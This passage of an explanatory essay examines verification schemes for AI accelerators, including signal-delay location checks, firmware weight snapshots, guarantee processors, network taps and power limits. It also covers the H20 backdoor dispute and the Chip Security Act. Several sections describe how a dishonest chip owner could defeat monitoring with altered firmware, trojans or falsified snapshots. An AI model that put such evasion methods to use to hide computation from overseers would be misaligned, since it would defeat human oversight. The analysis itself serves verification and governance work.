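House Republicans published their text of the defense bill, dated December 8. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes two of its chip provisions. The bill would cap shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States. It would also require the Commerce Department to deny all licenses to export the most advanced chips to companies based in countries of concern, including China and Russia. The report doesn't mention location checks, so it is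 unclear from this source whether the Chip Security Act survived the negotiations, and in what form.

### Checking what the chips compute

Location checks don't measure computation. Proposals for doing so differ mainly in how much they rely on the accelerator.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* proposed that firmware on each accelerator should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) The snapshot could be a hash, so that it wouldn't reveal the weights. The owner would keep a record of every large training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then:

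1. choose some of the owner's chips at random and collect their snapshots;
2. check that each snapshot matches a training run the owner has declared;
3. repeat short parts of that run to confirm that the record is genuine.

Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number of chips in secret.

Suppose an owner has 100,000 accelerators and uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 60 at random, the chance of missing all 5,000 is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. But this assumes the snapshots are genuine. If the owner has altered the firmware on those 5,000 chips to save snapshots from a permitted run, the inspectors could check every chip and find nothing wrong. A trojan that supplied false values to the firmware would have the same effect.

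Inspectors who check a training run by repeating part of it also need the results to match. Cankaya's software for exact reproduction doesn't yet cover training, so for now inspectors would have to accept small differences, which an owner might exploit.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), by James Petrie, Onni Aarne and others, proposes a "guarantee processor", separate from the accelerator, that would monitor how the accelerator was used and could stop work that broke the rules. Both would be inside an enclosure designed to resist or reveal tampering. The design is flexible because the parties could agree on new rules later and install them on the same hardware.

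This design doesn't require complete trust in the accelerator. If the guarantee processor can see everything that goes in and out, a large training run is harder to hide, even if the accelerator reports false usage figures. But the processor, the enclosure and the connections between them all have to be sound. The processor would lose most of its advantage if it relied on the accelerator's own counters.

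*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the 2025 report by Baker and colleagues, assumes that any single safeguard might fail, so it proposes six largely independent layers. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use separate monitoring equipment, such as network taps that record data on the cables and sensors that measure physical signals like power use. The other three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programs.

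A network tap would help inspectors check a declared workload without relying on the accelerator's own reports. The tap could record hashes of the data entering and leaving a group of chips. The owner would later supply the data for some randomly chosen periods, and the inspectors would check that it matched the hashes and repeat the calculation on other hardware. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attacks.

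### The H20 and distrust on both sides

The prover also has reasons to worry, because a verifier might supply a chip or monitoring device that secretly copies the prover's weights or can shut down the prover's data centers in a crisis. Since either side could benefit from an altered chip, each may distrust safeguards that the other finds reassuring.

The 2025 dispute over NVIDIA's H20 shows how this can happen even without an agreement to verify. NVIDIA designed the H20 for the Chinese market, reducing its performance to comply with US export rules. On July 31, about two weeks after NVIDIA said it would resume sales, China's internet regulator summoned the company over "serious security issues". According to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be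 shut down remotely.

NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a blog post that they shouldn't have any. He wrote that a built-in control that lets an authorized official disable a chip is also a weakness that hackers or a hostile state could use. He compared it with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s and that gave officials a way to read users' messages. Researchers found flaws in its design. Reber distinguished such controls from software that customers choose to install.

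The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Its reference to American experts is ambiguous, because people in the United States were proposing new tracking features at the time. An expert who says that a company could add location checks to its chips hasn't shown that it already does so secretly. But NVIDIA's denial was also hard for customers to confirm, because most of the GPU's firmware is closed and an update could add functions that the chip didn't have when it was sold.

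Supporters of the Chip Security Act say NVIDIA is objecting to something they haven't proposed. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that it forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The group quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Transformer adds that signal-delay checks don't reveal a chip's exact location or expose the data it is processing.

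The reply is convincing about signal-delay checks, because a chip that only signs a random number doesn't need a way to receive shutdown commands. But the quoted clause is weaker than the campaign's description, because a law that doesn't require kill switches can still allow companies to build them. Foster also told *MIT Technology Review* that he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027, requiring advanced GPUs to have a license verified before they can connect. Anyone who could withhold the license could prevent the GPU from being used, which is close to what China's regulator said it feared.

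On-site audits avoid this problem because they don't add any function to the chip. CAIS Action Fund presents them as an option for data centers with no outside connection. They work for counting chips, but an inspector who looks at a server can't see what it has been computing.

### Simple devices that both sides can inspect

Neither side can thoroughly inspect a modern accelerator. A small monitoring chip, such as one for a network tap or a power sensor, is more promising. The parties could agree on an open design and have it made with older technology, so its circuits would be large enough for both to examine. Puschner and colleagues found every planted change on the three older chips in their study. A published layout that both sides had reviewed would also reduce the golden-reference problem, but the design would have to avoid lookalike cells.

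Nuclear arms control has a more extreme version of this idea. In 2019, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype for inspecting nuclear warheads that used a 6502, a processor from 1975 with only a few thousand transistors. They reasoned that nobody making chips in the 1970s would have planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection. But the device only had to process slow radiation measurements. The original 6502 ran at about a million cycles a second, while a single 400-gigabit network link in a data center can carry 50 billion bytes a second. A monitor for AI chips would have to use newer technology or check only a small sample of the traffic.

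Random selection lets each side check devices made by the other. Suppose the verifier supplies 100 monitoring devices, and the prover takes apart 90 chosen at random and installs the other ten. If one device is altered, it has only a 10% chance of being installed. The parties would have to seal and guard the remaining ten, since either could tamper with one after the selection. Destroying nine out of ten devices is acceptable for cheap sensors but not for a data center's accelerators.

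The parties could also build the devices together. Britain and Norway did this for practice inspections of nuclear warheads. Their instrument took a sensitive measurement but displayed only whether the object had passed, because Norway wasn't allowed to learn the details of a weapon.

For an AI data center, each side might install its own tap on the same cable. To hide a discrepancy, the prover would have to compromise the verifier's tap. Secrecy is harder to protect, because the prover's data would pass through both taps and either could leak it. One solution is for the verifier's tap to send information only through equipment that the prover controls. If every message from the tap is a hash that the prover can also calculate, the prover can confirm that it contains nothing else. A tap that adds random numbers to its messages would be less suitable, since they could conceal stolen data.

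### Measurements outside the chip

Electricity is one limit on computation that holds whatever the accelerator reports. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, so at its top speed with 16-bit numbers it does about 1.4 trillion operations per joule. At that efficiency, a run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 20 gigawatt-hours. If a trustworthy meter showed that a site had used only 5 gigawatt-hours, its H100s couldn't have completed the run.

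The limit depends on knowing the chip's best possible efficiency. An H100 can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would halve the energy needed, and a secretly improved chip might need less still. Power use also gives only rough information about the type of work, since a busy site that used 100 gigawatt-hours might have been training a model or serving customers.

Another approach is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, since a trojan couldn't send data faster than the cable allows. Training spread over many chips requires frequent exchanges of data, while a chatbot can answer each customer with a small group. Suppose the groups exchange a 140-gigabyte update, as large as the model itself, after every training step. Over a link that carries one gigabyte a second, each exchange would take at least 140 seconds, and the exchanges for 100,000 steps would take at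 least 162 days.

New training methods may weaken this restriction or even make it useless. In tests on small models, DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, matched ordinary training with about 500 times less communication. In the example, that would reduce the 162 days to about eight hours.

The verifier can also compare declared work with what the chips could have done. Suppose network taps and recomputation let the verifier account for 90% of the capacity of 100,000 accelerators. The unexplained 10% equals the capacity of 10,000 chips, which would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations at the speed in the first example. The comparison would limit how quickly the owner could break the rules, though it wouldn't prove that the owner followed them.

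### Which schemes survive a dishonest accelerator

| Scheme | If the prover has altered the accelerator | What the prover has to fear |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-delay location check | Fails if another device has the chip's key; otherwise the distance limit holds | Disclosure of an approximate location; hidden functions in the firmware |
| Usage reports from the chip | Fails | Leaks or remote control through the firmware |
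| Saved training snapshots | Fails if the chip can falsify them | Exposure of training data when inspectors repeat part of a run |
| Guarantee processor | Can survive if the processor is sound and doesn't rely on the accelerator's reports | Leaks, or a forced shutdown |
| Network taps with recomputation | Survives if the taps cover all the traffic and enough of the work is rechecked | Leaks through a tap or during recomputation |
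| Power and bandwidth limits | Survives, but gives only rough limits | Very little, if the sensors are simple |
| On-site inspection | Survives for counting chips, but not for checking their work | Exposure of the site and its equipment |

The signal-delay check may be good enough for export enforcement, even though it depends on the key. Most smugglers probably can't extract keys from thousands of GPUs, and a false result for a few chips would do limited harm. A rival state has far more resources and could alter its chips before inspectors saw them. An agreement between states would therefore need evidence from taps, sensors and inspections that doesn't rely on the accelerator reporting accurately.

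Even these would miss a data center the verifier didn't know about. Shavit's proposal deals with this by tracking chips from the factory, which is easier while only a few companies can make advanced ones. Records of past exports would help too. Rehman points out that the committee's version of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department keep a register of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but doesn't require it to.
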